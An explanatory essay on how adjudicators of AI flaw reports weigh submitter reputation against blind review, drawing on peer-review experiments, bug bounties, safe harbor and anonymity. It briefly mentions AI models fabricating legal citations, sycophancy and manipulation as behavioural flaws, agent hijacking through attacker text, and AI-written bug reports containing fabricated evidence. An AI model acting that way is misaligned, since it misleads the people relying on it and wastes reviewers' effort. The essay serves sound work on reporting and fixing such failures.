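# Reputation weighting versus blind review when adjudicating reports of model failures

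## Reports of model failures and who decides on them

People outside an AI developer often find failures in its models that its own staff missed. In a flaw report, a person, group or automated agent (the submitter) claims that an AI system behaved, or can be made to behave, in a way that breaks a stated or implied policy or causes harm. An adjudicator decides whether the report is valid, new, serious and worth a reward. Adjudicators can handle the submitter's identity in two established ways. Under reputation weighting, they give more attention or belief to reports from submitters with good records, as commercial platforms for reporting security bugs do. Under blind review, they judge the report without seeing who sent it, as many scientific journals and conferences do with manuscripts. Organized reporting of AI failures is recent, so most evidence about either practice comes from science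 and software security, and it applies only partly to AI.

### The life of a flaw report

At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, a participant with a background in policy research asked the language model OLMo for legal advice. OLMo gave it readily, but some of the answers were wrong or made up, and the participant filed a flaw report. OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, had published a model card (a document stating what a model can do and what it is for) whose wording was broad enough to cover legal advice. The adjudicators accepted the point and changed the card to exclude that use. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes this case, one of 200 reports that 495 participants prepared over two days.

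Most submitters worked in a web interface that recorded every prompt and answer. They added a written argument that the record contradicted the model card, then sent both to Bugcrowd, a commercial platform for reporting security bugs, where adjudicators could reply with questions. The adjudicators, who came from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, triaged the reports with quick checks and fully reviewed only those that passed. They returned most reports at the first check because the flaw looked insignificant. The most common fault was offering a single example of a failure that the panel already knew about.

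The next stage is reproduction, which confirms that the failure happens. Elsewhere an adjudicator reruns the submitter's prompts. At DEF CON the log provided much of this confirmation, since nobody could present the failing runs and leave out the rest. The verdict covers validity and severity, and the adjudicators based it on a rubric with three questions: whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. Severity had no separate scale, but the panel came to express something like it in the size of the award, with $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for proof of a more systematic failure. The adjudicators also had to weed out duplicates. Credit came last, and the organizers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. McGregor and colleagues compare each of these decisions to a "mini-peer review".

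OpenAI's safety and security teams sort reports to its ongoing Safety Bug Bounty program and pass along any that fit the other team's scope. According to SecurityWeek, the top reward is $7,500, for high-severity problems that can be reproduced consistently, and OpenAI has discretion over the amount.

### Definitions and recipients

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four terms that people often confuse. A flaw is any condition or behavior that makes it possible to violate an explicit or implicit policy about the safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. An incident is a real-world event that has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. Hazard and vulnerability both mean a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers tend to say hazard, and security professionals say vulnerability when they mean threats to software.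 Flaw is the broadest term and requires neither bad intent nor actual harm.

OLMo's legal advice was a flaw in this sense. The AI Incident Database includes two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that a chatbot had invented. Usage varies, though. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents too, and they found no consensus definition as of July 2025.

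Longpre and colleagues also surveyed 12 prominent reporting systems, comparing what each accepts, what information it collects and what happens to a report afterwards. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations. The recipients of reports fall roughly into three groups.

| Recipient | Systems in the survey | Whose AI systems | Kinds of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI (two forms) | Their own | Mostly vulnerabilities; one OpenAI form takes reports of harmful content |
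| Coordinators, who pass reports on to affected parties | CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, MITRE ATLAS, Mozilla's 0DIN | Any | Varies, with an emphasis on security |
| Incident databases and frameworks | AI Incident Database, AIAAIC, AVID, OECD | Any | Hazards and vulnerabilities; all but AVID also take incidents |

The reporting forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know which channels existed. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even where the same flaw plausibly affects several companies' models. Their solution is FLARE-AI, an open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. When it launched in July 2026, the demonstration version delivered reports to only a few organizations (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre,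 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*).

Governments also receive some reports. Wei and Heim list China, the European Union, California and South Korea as the jurisdictions that had adopted reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI by November 2025, and California's law also provides for a public hotline. But only the developer of a closed commercial model can change the model itself, so the adjudicator whose decision matters most often works for, or on behalf of, the company that a valid report would embarrass. The survey covers form design and reporting routes but has no figures on how often recipients rule correctly.

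### What a rerun can settle

Most software bugs recur when someone repeats the same steps on the same version, but language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and a dangerous answer in the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four open models 876 harmful requests, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests received different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across runs. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the result of many runs 92.5% of the time. The models were small and the requests did not use jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards), so the exact rates may not hold for large commercial systems.

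If a failure appears in a share *p* of runs, then *n* independent reruns all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Ten reruns have about a 35% chance of missing a dangerous answer that appears in one run in ten, and an adjudicator needs 29 reruns to bring that chance below 5%. The calculation also assumes that the adjudicator is testing the same system as the reporter. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the version, the access route and the user's location, but most forms collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

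For reports that an attacker's text can hijack an AI agent, OpenAI requires the behavior to be reproducible at least half the time. This threshold is easy to apply, but it excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which an attacker may be able to repeat until it succeeds, so choosing the threshold also means deciding which risks matter.

Even a reproducible output may not break any clear policy. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, on 60 medical scenarios under 16 conditions each. TechBriefly (2026) reports that three physicians had set the correct level of urgency for every case. The chatbot did not send the user to an emergency room in 52% of the cases that needed one. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), OpenAI has said that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". If this result were submitted as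 a flaw report, an adjudicator could accept every number in it and still dispute whether the chatbot had violated a policy. The definition of a flaw includes implicit policies, which helps the submitter, but someone has to specify what the implicit policy is.

Wei and Heim give an example from the car industry of what vague disclosure requirements allow. When the US road safety regulator's requirements were unclear, manufacturers under investigation denied that the problems were safety-related, and one later issued a recall for the same problems.

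Severity is even harder to judge. The DEF CON panel found that whether an answer was harmful sometimes depended on why the user wanted it, and that material that is taboo or illegal in one culture is acceptable in another. Experts whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that flattery or subtle misinformation may look minor in a single conversation but become severe across a society. FLARE-AI now has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, but someone still has to weigh one against the other.

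Others can therefore use reruns and logs to check whether the output in a flaw report occurs, how often, and whether the submitter described it accurately. Someone must still judge whether the output breaks the policy, whether several failures amount to a systematic flaw, and how bad the consequences are. Software can detect duplicate reports with identical prompts, but deciding whether reports with slightly different prompts describe the same flaw takes judgment. Counting failures also takes some judgment, because someone or something has to label each output. Larsen's two AI judges, using the same rubric, agreed on 89.1% of labels.

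The nonprofit evaluator Transluce draws a similar line when deciding how to disclose its own findings. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, which are reproducible, fixable and widely agreed to be undesirable, from behavioral flaws such as sycophancy or manipulation, which call for "more subjective judgment". The policy places most of the issues Transluce assesses in the behavioral category.

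This division matters for whether adjudicators should know who sent a report. Rerunning a prompt has the same expected result whoever wrote it, though the sender's name can affect how many reruns an adjudicator does. On the part that requires judgment, the name can also sway the adjudicator's answer.

### Two errors and who pays for them

An adjudicator can accept a false report or dismiss a true one. When a false report is accepted, the developer pays a reward and engineers spend time looking for a problem that doesn't exist. Users may also be worse off if the developer responds by making the model refuse harmless requests. When a true report is dismissed, the flaw remains, and the people it later harms bear most of the consequences. The submitter loses credit and may not report again. A wrongful dismissal is also harder to notice, because nobody keeps investigating a report after the adjudicator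 closes it.

Suppose accepting a false report causes a loss of *A*, dismissing a true one causes a loss of *D*, and the adjudicator thinks the report has probability *q* of being true. Accepting then has the lower expected loss whenever *q* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *D*). If a wrongful dismissal causes nine times the loss of a wrongful acceptance, the adjudicator should accept any report with more than a 10% chance of being true. The threshold rises to 50% if the two losses are equal. A developer that counts only its own losses will tend to put *D* too low and so set the threshold higher than its users would want. Adjudicators can also check a report further, which reduces both errors but takes time away from other reports.

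### Three ways of hiding a name

In blind review, the adjudicator sees the report but not the submitter's name. Other people may still know the name, such as intake staff who check the submitter's record and arrange payment. Hiding the name from the adjudicator protects the verdict from favoritism, but it gives the submitter little protection against the company, which still has the name.

Anonymous reporting hides the submitter's name from everyone and attaches no lasting identity to the report. Wei and Heim distinguish it from confidential reporting, in which some recipients know who the submitter is, and from open reporting. In a longer version of their paper, Wei and Heim (2025) note that anonymous reports may be less reliable and can make follow-up difficult or impossible. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, recommend interfaces that would at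 least partly solve the follow-up problem by letting a submitter stay anonymous while answering questions from the developer as it reproduces and fixes the flaw.

A pseudonym is a lasting handle that need not reveal the submitter's legal name. Because it can carry a track record from one report to the next, it does not make review blind. An adjudicator who recognizes a handle with fifty accepted reports knows much of what they would have learned from a name. A program can combine pseudonyms with blind review by hiding the pseudonyms from whoever reaches the verdict.

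### The conflict between the two practices

The argument for using reputation starts from adjudicators' limited time. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) reports that many AI-written submissions to bug bounty programs look credible but contain fabricated evidence, which reviewers spend hours disproving. GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme after a flood of such reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). An adjudicator who ignores submitters' records loses information that could show which reports to read first, so a true report of a dangerous flaw can wait behind false ones. McGregor and colleagues recommend a reputation system for future events after spot checks at DEF CON turned up several submissions whose arguments did not match their own data. They write that they would block such submitters in a commercial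 setting.

The argument for blind review is that the adjudicator has to rule on the current report, while a good record is evidence about the submitter's past ones. Where the policy is vague and severity is open to dispute, an adjudicator who knows the submitter's name can end up resolving doubts in favor of well-known submitters and against unknown ones. The people best placed to notice a failure may also have no record. A nurse who sees a chatbot give dangerous advice may file one flaw report in her life. Wei and Heim argue for collecting reports from many different groups because knowledge of AI incidents is likely to be scattered among them. A system that favors established submitters works against that.

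Both sides can cite the case of one DEF CON participant, a security engineer. His first submissions were single-prompt jailbreaks, which the panel rejected as insufficient evidence, and a reputation score based on them would have counted against him. He later demonstrated systematic failures and won a $1,000 bonus for the "greatest body of work". But he did so through repeated conversations with adjudicators who knew who he was.

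## What experiments on peer review show about hiding authors' names

Researchers have tested blind review most thoroughly in scientific publishing. Most medical journals use single-blind review, in which reviewers see the authors' names but authors don't learn who reviewed them. Double-blind review hides the authors' names as well. Since the late 1980s, several journals and conferences have randomly assigned papers or reviewers to one system or the other and compared the verdicts.

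### The same paper under different names

The simplest test is to send one paper to many reviewers and show only some of them the authors' names. Kanu Okike and colleagues did this at an orthopedics journal in 2014 and 2015, using a fabricated study about communication and safety during surgery that listed two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Of the 119 reviewers, 62 saw the names and 57 did not. According to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016), 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not.

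The paper also contained five deliberate errors. Both groups found about the same number, on average fewer than one, so the trial could hardly have detected a difference in vigilance. In an interview for Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities*, Okike said that the reviewers who saw the names gave marks around one point higher on a ten-point scale, including for the methods. Okike also pointed out that several randomized trials from 1998 had found no bias of this kind.

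Okike's trial had no version with an obscure author, so it could not show whether unknown names do harm. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) added that comparison, using a finance paper co-written by two of the team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith was a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations, and Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at Chapman University, which kept the institution constant. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's and some neither.

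A name in the invitation can affect who agrees to review, so the main comparison uses the 313 reports from people whose invitation named no author. Of these reviewers, 23% recommended rejection when the manuscript carried Smith's name, 48% when it carried no name and 65% when it carried Inoua's. About 21% of those who saw Smith's name recommended accepting the paper as it stood, compared with 2% in each of the other groups. Those who saw Smith's name were also more likely to agree that the paper's information was new and that the data supported its conclusions, although everyone had read the same text.

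The penalty for the unknown author was less robust than the laureate's advantage. In ordinary single-blind review, the invitation names the author, and the people who agreed to review a paper by Inoua were more lenient than those who accepted an anonymous invitation. Once Huber and colleagues adjusted for this, Inoua's results no longer differed significantly from those under full anonymity, though Smith's still did. The trial also used a single paper and an extreme contrast between authors, and few submissions come from Nobel laureates.

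### Hundreds of real submissions

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, measured the effect of hiding authors' names on ordinary papers at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining. The program chairs randomly split the reviewers into two pools, only one of which could see authors' names and institutions. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each pool, although 47 papers received only three reviews.

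The analysis asks whether single-blind reviewers favored certain authors more than the quality of their papers would explain. As a stand-in for quality, it uses the average score from the two blind reviewers. The model is

odds of a positive single-blind score = exp(β₀ + β₁ × blind score + β₂ × famous author + …),

with further terms for top universities, top companies and other traits. A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive score by 1.63, an author from one of the top 50 universities by 1.58, and an author from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook by 2.10. For a paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of a positive score, a famous author would raise the chance to about 41% and a top company to about 47%. The multiplier for papers with a female author was 0.78, which was not statistically significant.

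Names also influenced which papers reviewers wanted to read. Before papers were assigned, reviewers bid on the ones that interested them. Those who could see names bid on 22% fewer papers and slightly favored papers from top universities and companies.

*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) showed that this method can find bias where none exists. Suppose papers from top universities are better on average. Two blind reviewers give only a rough estimate of a paper's quality, and at WSDM their scores had a correlation of 0.38. If a paper from a top university and one from elsewhere get the same blind score, the first is probably better, because its reviewers are more likely to have scored it too low. Single-blind reviewers who paid no attention to names would still tend to rate it higher, and the difference would appear in the model as an effect of the university.

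This error can be large. In a simple linear version of the model, the average of two scores with a correlation of 0.38 has a reliability of 2(0.38)/(1 + 0.38), or about 0.55. Roughly 45% of any real difference in quality between the groups would then look like favoritism. In simulations with no bias, Stelmakh and colleagues found that a test meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time could do so half the time or more. They add that the bidding may have distorted the comparison, since reviewers who saw names could partly choose their papers by author. They did not try to determine whether WSDM's reviewers were biased. The exact multipliers are therefore less trustworthy than the direction of the effect, which agrees with the single-paper trials, where no estimate of quality is needed because the paper is always the same.

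A later experiment avoided both problems. Uchida (2025), in *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal*, randomly assigned 245 reviewers at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, to blind or non-blind review, then randomly gave each of 657 submissions to two reviewers of each kind. This allows a direct comparison of the score gap between two groups of authors with and without blinding. Non-blind reviewers scored students' papers nearly a quarter of a standard deviation below other papers, and blinding shrank this gap by more than 60%. It shrank the gap between the top 20 institutions and the rest by about 30%. If the conference had used only the blind scores, the gap in acceptance rates between students and others would have almost disappeared. The results by gender were too noisy to support a conclusion.

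### Mixed results and noisy reviewers

Other trials make it harder to generalize about whom blinding helps. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) compared the two systems on 530 submissions to a conference on judgment and decision making. At least three reviewers assessed each submission under each system. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions under one system were also top-rated under the other.

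Blinding caused only part of that disagreement. The machine learning conference NIPS sent some papers through two parallel committees working under the same rules. According to Tomkins and colleagues, the results implied that a second round would accept only 38 to 64% of the same papers. An overlap of 40% is at the low end of what reviewers' ordinary inconsistency produces. Pleskac said in INFORMS's *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer* (2025) that variability between reviewers was "by far the strongest effect" in the study.

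Blinding reduced only some of the biases that Pleskac and colleagues measured. Reviewers who saw names favored submissions with senior coauthors and rated Asian first authors lower than White ones, and blinding weakened both tendencies. Male first authors received slightly higher ratings in both systems, but the gap was somewhat larger when names were hidden. One possible reason, mentioned in an earlier version of the paper, is that reviewers who can see names sometimes make allowances for underrepresented groups. Yet submissions with a larger share of male coauthors did worse under blinding, which does not fit neatly with a general advantage for men. First authors who were PhD students did better when their names were visible, the opposite of what Uchida found for students at Cosyne. Whether blinding helps or hurts a group seems to depend on what reviewers in the field think of that group.

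The machine learning conference ICLR switched from single-blind to double-blind review in 2018. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) compares the years before and after the switch, using ICLR's records of 5,027 papers. Scores for papers by the most-cited third of authors fell after the switch, while scores for the other two thirds did not change significantly. Acceptance decisions hardly changed, because many of the affected papers were good enough to be accepted without the higher scores. The study was not randomized, so something else about 2018 could explain the drop, although scores showed no similar change between 2018 and 2019, when both years were double-blind.

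Reviewers of the same ICLR paper also disagreed more after the switch. Some of their earlier agreement may have come from the name, since reviewers who all defer to the same famous name will agree whether or not the paper is good. The increase in disagreement therefore doesn't necessarily mean that reviews got worse. Changing the rating scale had a larger effect than blinding. *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias*, Sun's summary for general readers, reports that prestige bias fell about four times as much when ICLR replaced its ten-point scale with four possible scores in 2020. With a coarse scale, reviewers can't raise a score slightly for a name they like.

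The journal *Functional Ecology* ran another large trial between 2019 and 2022, randomly choosing which of 1,432 papers would carry their authors' names when sent to reviewers. Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions*, found that blinding lowered ratings overall. Authors from richer countries and countries with better English did much better than others when reviewers could see who they were, but the groups had similar results when reviewers could not. Blinding had no effect on gender differences. Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024), in *Editors Are Biased Too*, reanalyzed the data and found that editors were also biased, even after controlling for the reviewers' bias and the quality of the papers. They recommend hiding authors' names from editors too.

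Some experiments have found that authors' identities have little effect on reviewers. In an early trial of 1,498 papers at the *American Economic Review*, hiding authors' names had no significant effect for those at the best or the worst institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers knew who they were. Williams, in *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review*, describes an experiment in which changing the investigators' names on real grant proposals made no meaningful difference by race or gender. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* cites a survey in which 899 public health professors each rated four abstracts. Changing the authors' listed country from a poor one to a rich one made the professors more likely to recommend one abstract to a colleague, but results for the other three were inconclusive.

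The trials provide much stronger evidence of an advantage for famous authors than of any general effect of gender or country. One exception to that advantage is an older study, cited by Sun and colleagues, in which more productive authors scored higher under double-blind review.

### How reviewers learn the names anyway

Reviewers still guess who wrote a paper when the names are removed. Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, measured how often this happened at three conferences on software engineering and programming languages in 2016. Reviewers were asked on the review form whether they thought they could identify an author and, if so, whom.

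| | ASE | OOPSLA | PLDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that included a guess | 14% | 30% | 26% |
| Guesses that named at least one author correctly | 72% | 85% | 74% |
| Papers for which at least one reviewer guessed correctly | 25% | 50% | 44% |
| Acceptance rate of papers with no guesses | 21% | 21% | 7% |
| Acceptance rate of papers with a correct guess | 22% | 32% | 22% |
| Acceptance rate of papers with only wrong guesses | 23% | 25% | 25% |

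Most reviewers did not guess, but those who did were usually right. At two of the conferences, close to half the papers had at least one reviewer who identified an author. At ASE, reviewers most often said they had guessed from the topic. Others relied on references to earlier work, data or code, or had already read a draft. Experts guessed more often than other reviewers but were not significantly more accurate.

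The PLDI acceptance rates suggest that a reviewer's opinion of a paper sometimes influences their guess about who wrote it. Papers whose reviewers guessed wrongly were accepted about as often as those whose reviewers guessed correctly, and far more often than papers with no guesses. Le Goues and colleagues think that reviewers may have been more likely to connect work they liked with researchers they knew. They acknowledge that all of them had chaired the review process at one of these conferences and already supported double-blind review.

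Authors also reveal themselves by posting papers online before review. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) anonymously surveyed reviewers at two double-blind conferences in 2021, ICML and EC. More than a third admitted deliberately searching the internet for a paper assigned to them. At ICML, 11% of the relevant reviewers had already seen a given preprint from the ten best-ranked institutions, against 7% for other institutions. Preprints therefore weaken blinding a little more for the authors who gain most from being recognized.

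Software can now guess who wrote many papers. Bauersfeld, Romero and colleagues (2022), in *Cracking Double-Blind Review*, trained a neural network on papers' text and the names in their bibliographies. In collections of papers by up to 2,000 authors, it attributed as many as 73% of the papers correctly. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave general-purpose language models only a title, an abstract and five possible authors who worked on similar topics. The better model ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers managed 11% on the same kind of task, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The models came from before 2025, so current ones may do better, but a real reviewer would first have to come up with the candidates.

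Software bugs can also reveal names. In November 2025, one in OpenReview, the website that handles ICLR's submissions, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers. ICLR (2025) reported that someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's submissions, and that outsiders had harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organizers restored the reviews to their state before the discussion period and gave every paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.

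Leaks also tend to make trials on real papers understate the effect of names. If a fifth of the "blind" reviewers know the author and react just as they would to a printed name, the measured gap between the conditions is only four fifths of the real effect. Okike's fabricated paper and Huber's unpublished one largely avoided this problem because reviewers could not find them online.

### Which verdict was right

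In Huber's trial, the rejection rate for one paper ranged from 23% to 65% depending on which author's name reviewers saw. These rates cannot all reflect the paper's merit, but the experiment doesn't show which is closest. Reviewers who saw the laureate's name did best if the paper deserved to be published, while those who saw Inoua's name did best if it was poor.

If verdicts differ when reviewers can see authors' names, the names are changing the verdicts, but the difference doesn't show whether the changes are for better or worse. We therefore can't assume that the blind verdict is correct and that any departure from it is bias. A reviewer could reasonably think that a few hours with a manuscript are a weak test of it, and that an author whose previous papers held up has probably written another sound one. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that names may give reviewers prior information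 that improves their overall judgment. The less reliable the reading, the more weight such information deserves, provided that the reviewer's beliefs about authors are accurate.

To compare the accuracy of blind and non-blind scores, researchers need an independent measure of quality. Uchida followed the Cosyne submissions for five years and recorded whether they were published and how often they were cited. Blind scores predicted these outcomes as well as non-blind scores did. The papers that each system would have selected were also of similar quality, and Uchida could rule out an average difference of more than about five citations. In the study by Pleskac and colleagues, both scores predicted eventual publication about equally well. At ICLR, papers rejected in the first double-blind year gathered fewer citations over two years than those rejected the year before, which suggests that reviewers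 had become better at recognizing weak papers. But Sun and colleagues point out that blind reviewers may instead be harsher on novel work, which often takes longer to attract citations.

Citations are a flawed measure because famous authors attract them partly by being famous. But if fame also raises review scores, scores from reviewers who knew the names should predict citations better than blind scores do. At Cosyne they did not, which makes it harder to argue that the names gave reviewers much useful information there.

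Uchida ran a second experiment to find out why names mattered, in which reviewers predicted how each paper would fare. Part of the penalty for students came from mistaken beliefs about the quality of their papers. A larger part came from other considerations, especially how good a talk the reviewer expected. Neither explained the advantage of top institutions. If reviewers had used names only as accurate evidence of quality, hiding the names should have led to worse selections.

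Suppose reviewers correctly believe that well-known authors write better papers on average. They will still score an excellent paper by an unknown author lower than an equally good one by a famous author, because they adjust their estimate of each paper towards the average for its author's group. These mistakes fall mainly on good work by unknown authors, and average quality does not capture them.

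### What carries over to flaw reports

Peer reviewers rarely repeat an experiment before judging it, but an adjudicator of a flaw report can often rerun the prompt. The submitter's name can still bias the result if it affects how many times the adjudicator reruns the prompt. For a failure that occurs in one run out of ten, the chance of missing it is about 35% if a well-known submitter gets ten reruns and about 73% if an unknown one gets three. Giving every report that reaches this stage the same number of reruns would remove this difference without hiding anyone's name.

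The rest of the verdict looks much more like peer review. The panel at DEF CON asked whether a flaw was important and whether the evidence supported it. Huber's reviewers answered similar questions about whether the subject was worth investigating and whether the data supported the conclusions, and they answered both more favorably when they saw the laureate's name. It is reasonable to expect names to influence judgments of severity and of vague policies too. This is an argument by analogy, and bug bounty programs provide more direct evidence.

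The analogy with peer review is limited in two ways. First, scientific conferences mostly receive sincere work by trained researchers, while people who run bug bounties also receive fabricated reports. Hiding names did no measurable harm at Cosyne, but a submitter's history could be far more useful where many submissions are worthless. Second, fame in science reflects citations, institutions and prizes, while a submitter's record on a bounty platform reflects verdicts on earlier reports, some of which somebody checked by reproducing the problem. Such a record may predict the quality of the next report better than a university's name predicts the quality of the next paper, so the experiments cannot show that adjudicators should ignore it.

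The findings about noise probably apply to flaw reports too, since they concern human judgment more than science. If two careful reviewers agree only weakly about a paper, a single adjudicator's severity rating probably depends a good deal on who the adjudicator is. A second independent opinion on serious or disputed reports would help, whether or not names are hidden. Choosing by lottery among the best submissions, as Pleskac has suggested for a conference, would be a poor way to handle flaw reports, because a flaw may harm people if a good report of it is left out. The ICLR result on rating scales is easier to apply. An adjudicator who has to pick one of four severity levels has less room to reward a familiar name than one who can set any dollar amount up to a limit.

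Adjudicators could often identify submitters despite blinding, perhaps more easily than reviewers identify authors in science. People who find jailbreaks often post them publicly, which has the same effect as a preprint. A report may contain a link to the submitter's own code or an account name in a screenshot, and regular submitters reuse favorite techniques. Intake staff can delete the links and account names, but they can't disguise a technique without damaging the report. Adjudicators may also need to ask the submitter questions, and could recognize the writing in the replies. To test how well its blinding works, a developer could copy the question from the 2016 conferences and ask adjudicators after each verdict who they think the submitter is.

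A developer could also repeat the WSDM experiment on flaw reports, showing the submitter's name to some adjudicators and hiding it from others. If the dispute is about whether a failure occurs, the developer could rerun the model enough times to see which group was right.

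## Anonymity as protection for the person who reports

Blind review keeps a submitter's name from swaying the verdict, but some submitters want their names withheld because the company could punish them. An employee or contractor might lose a job, and an outside tester might lose access to the model or face a lawsuit.

### Bans, lawsuits and lost jobs

The developer of a closed model controls every account that can access it, so a ban can end a tester's research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre wrote in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies were implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who demonstrated safety flaws. Terms of service add a legal risk. According to Longpre and Appel, these terms may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a broad reading of those phrases can deter people from looking for flaws. A tester who runs a script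 to measure how often a failure occurs might break the rule against automatic data collection.

Similar fears discourage reporting in other industries. Wei and Heim list legal uncertainty and fear of liability among the most common reasons people give for not reporting. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the other side in a lawsuit could not obtain the reports.

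Employees have more to lose than most outside testers. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026), from a company that sells reporting software, covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organizations received in 2025 through misconduct hotlines and other internal channels. Investigators upheld 16% of retaliation complaints, compared with a median of 44% for all reports. Either many of these complaints are unfounded or an employer's motive is hard to prove. An employee deciding whether to report can't tell which, and may notice only that such complaints seldom succeed.

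### Safe harbor

A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith. HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, offers companies a standard text that defines good faith as testing to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the findings used mainly to improve security or safety. The definition excludes extortion. HackerOne recommends that the promise apply automatically, without requiring submitters to accept extra terms. It also advises companies not to decide alone what counts as good faith, and not to withdraw the protection after a disagreement.

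The older promises were written for people who probe websites and software, and it was unclear whether they covered someone who talks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched a separate safe harbor for AI research, which covers unintended outputs and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. New programs on the platform get the older safe harbor by default but have to opt in to the AI one. Opting in doesn't add products to a program's scope.

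A safe harbor binds only the company that adopts it, so it doesn't prevent legal action by a prosecutor or by another company whose service the test touched. CyberScoop reports that in 2022 the US Justice Department stopped seeking charges for good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law. It describes HackerOne's framework as an attempt to get similar protection for research on AI flaws.

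Many safe harbors also cover only legal action, which leaves the developer free to close the tester's account. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that safe harbors should also cover suspensions and loss of access if the tester can show they kept to the stated conditions. Developers could promise this by contract without waiting for legislation.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) offered comprehensive protection to outside evaluators, and that company policies often discouraged them. A standard text for such protection now exists, but adopting it is voluntary, so testers still have to check each developer's policy. HackerOne makes this easier by putting a badge on the page of every program that has adopted one of its safe harbors.

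None of this helps employees much, because a promise about outside testing doesn't limit what an employer can do to its staff. Employees depend on the company's whistleblowing policy, which they and outsiders can assess only if they can read it. Fortune (2025) reports that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies on safety, named Google's transparency about its whistleblowing policy as one of the industry's improvements.

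A safe harbor is useful to people who trust the company to keep its word. Anonymity can protect the rest.

### Where people can report anonymously

In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, three of 12 systems accepted anonymous reports: Anthropic's vulnerability form on HackerOne, the CERT/CC form and the AI Incident Database. The researchers last checked the first two in July 2025 and the third in September, so the count is more than a year old and any of the forms may have changed.

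Of the three organizations that accepted anonymous reports, Anthropic was the only AI developer. Someone who wanted to report a flaw in a Google or OpenAI model anonymously could go to CERT/CC, which accepts only vulnerability reports, or to the AI Incident Database, a public catalog that can't fix the model. FLARE-AI, the form that Longpre and colleagues built, originally required contact details. They made these optional after the people they consulted pointed out that the requirement was a barrier to anonymous reporting. A submitter can also download the finished report without giving a name or leaving a copy on the server.

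Leaving a name off the form may not be enough to hide who filed the report. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they wanted session identifiers, which let them find a conversation in their logs. A session can be traced to an account, and an account to an email address or a payment card. Even without the identifier, a developer could search its logs for the exact prompt in the report. An intermediary could make this harder by reproducing the failure from its own account with a reworded prompt and forwarding only that transcript. This would work for a common failure, but perhaps not for one that depends on precise wording or on what a chatbot remembers about a particular user.

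### What the hotline figures show

In NAVEX's data on corporate hotlines, 55% of reports at the median organization were anonymous in 2025. The median organization fully or partly substantiated 34% of its anonymous reports and 50% of its named ones. The gap has hardly changed in three years.

A report can be valid, meaning that its claim is true, without being verifiable, meaning that an investigator can establish whether the claim is true. Anonymous reports may therefore be harder to verify without being less often true. NAVEX leaves out cases that investigators closed for "insufficient information", which removes some unverifiable reports but doesn't settle the question.

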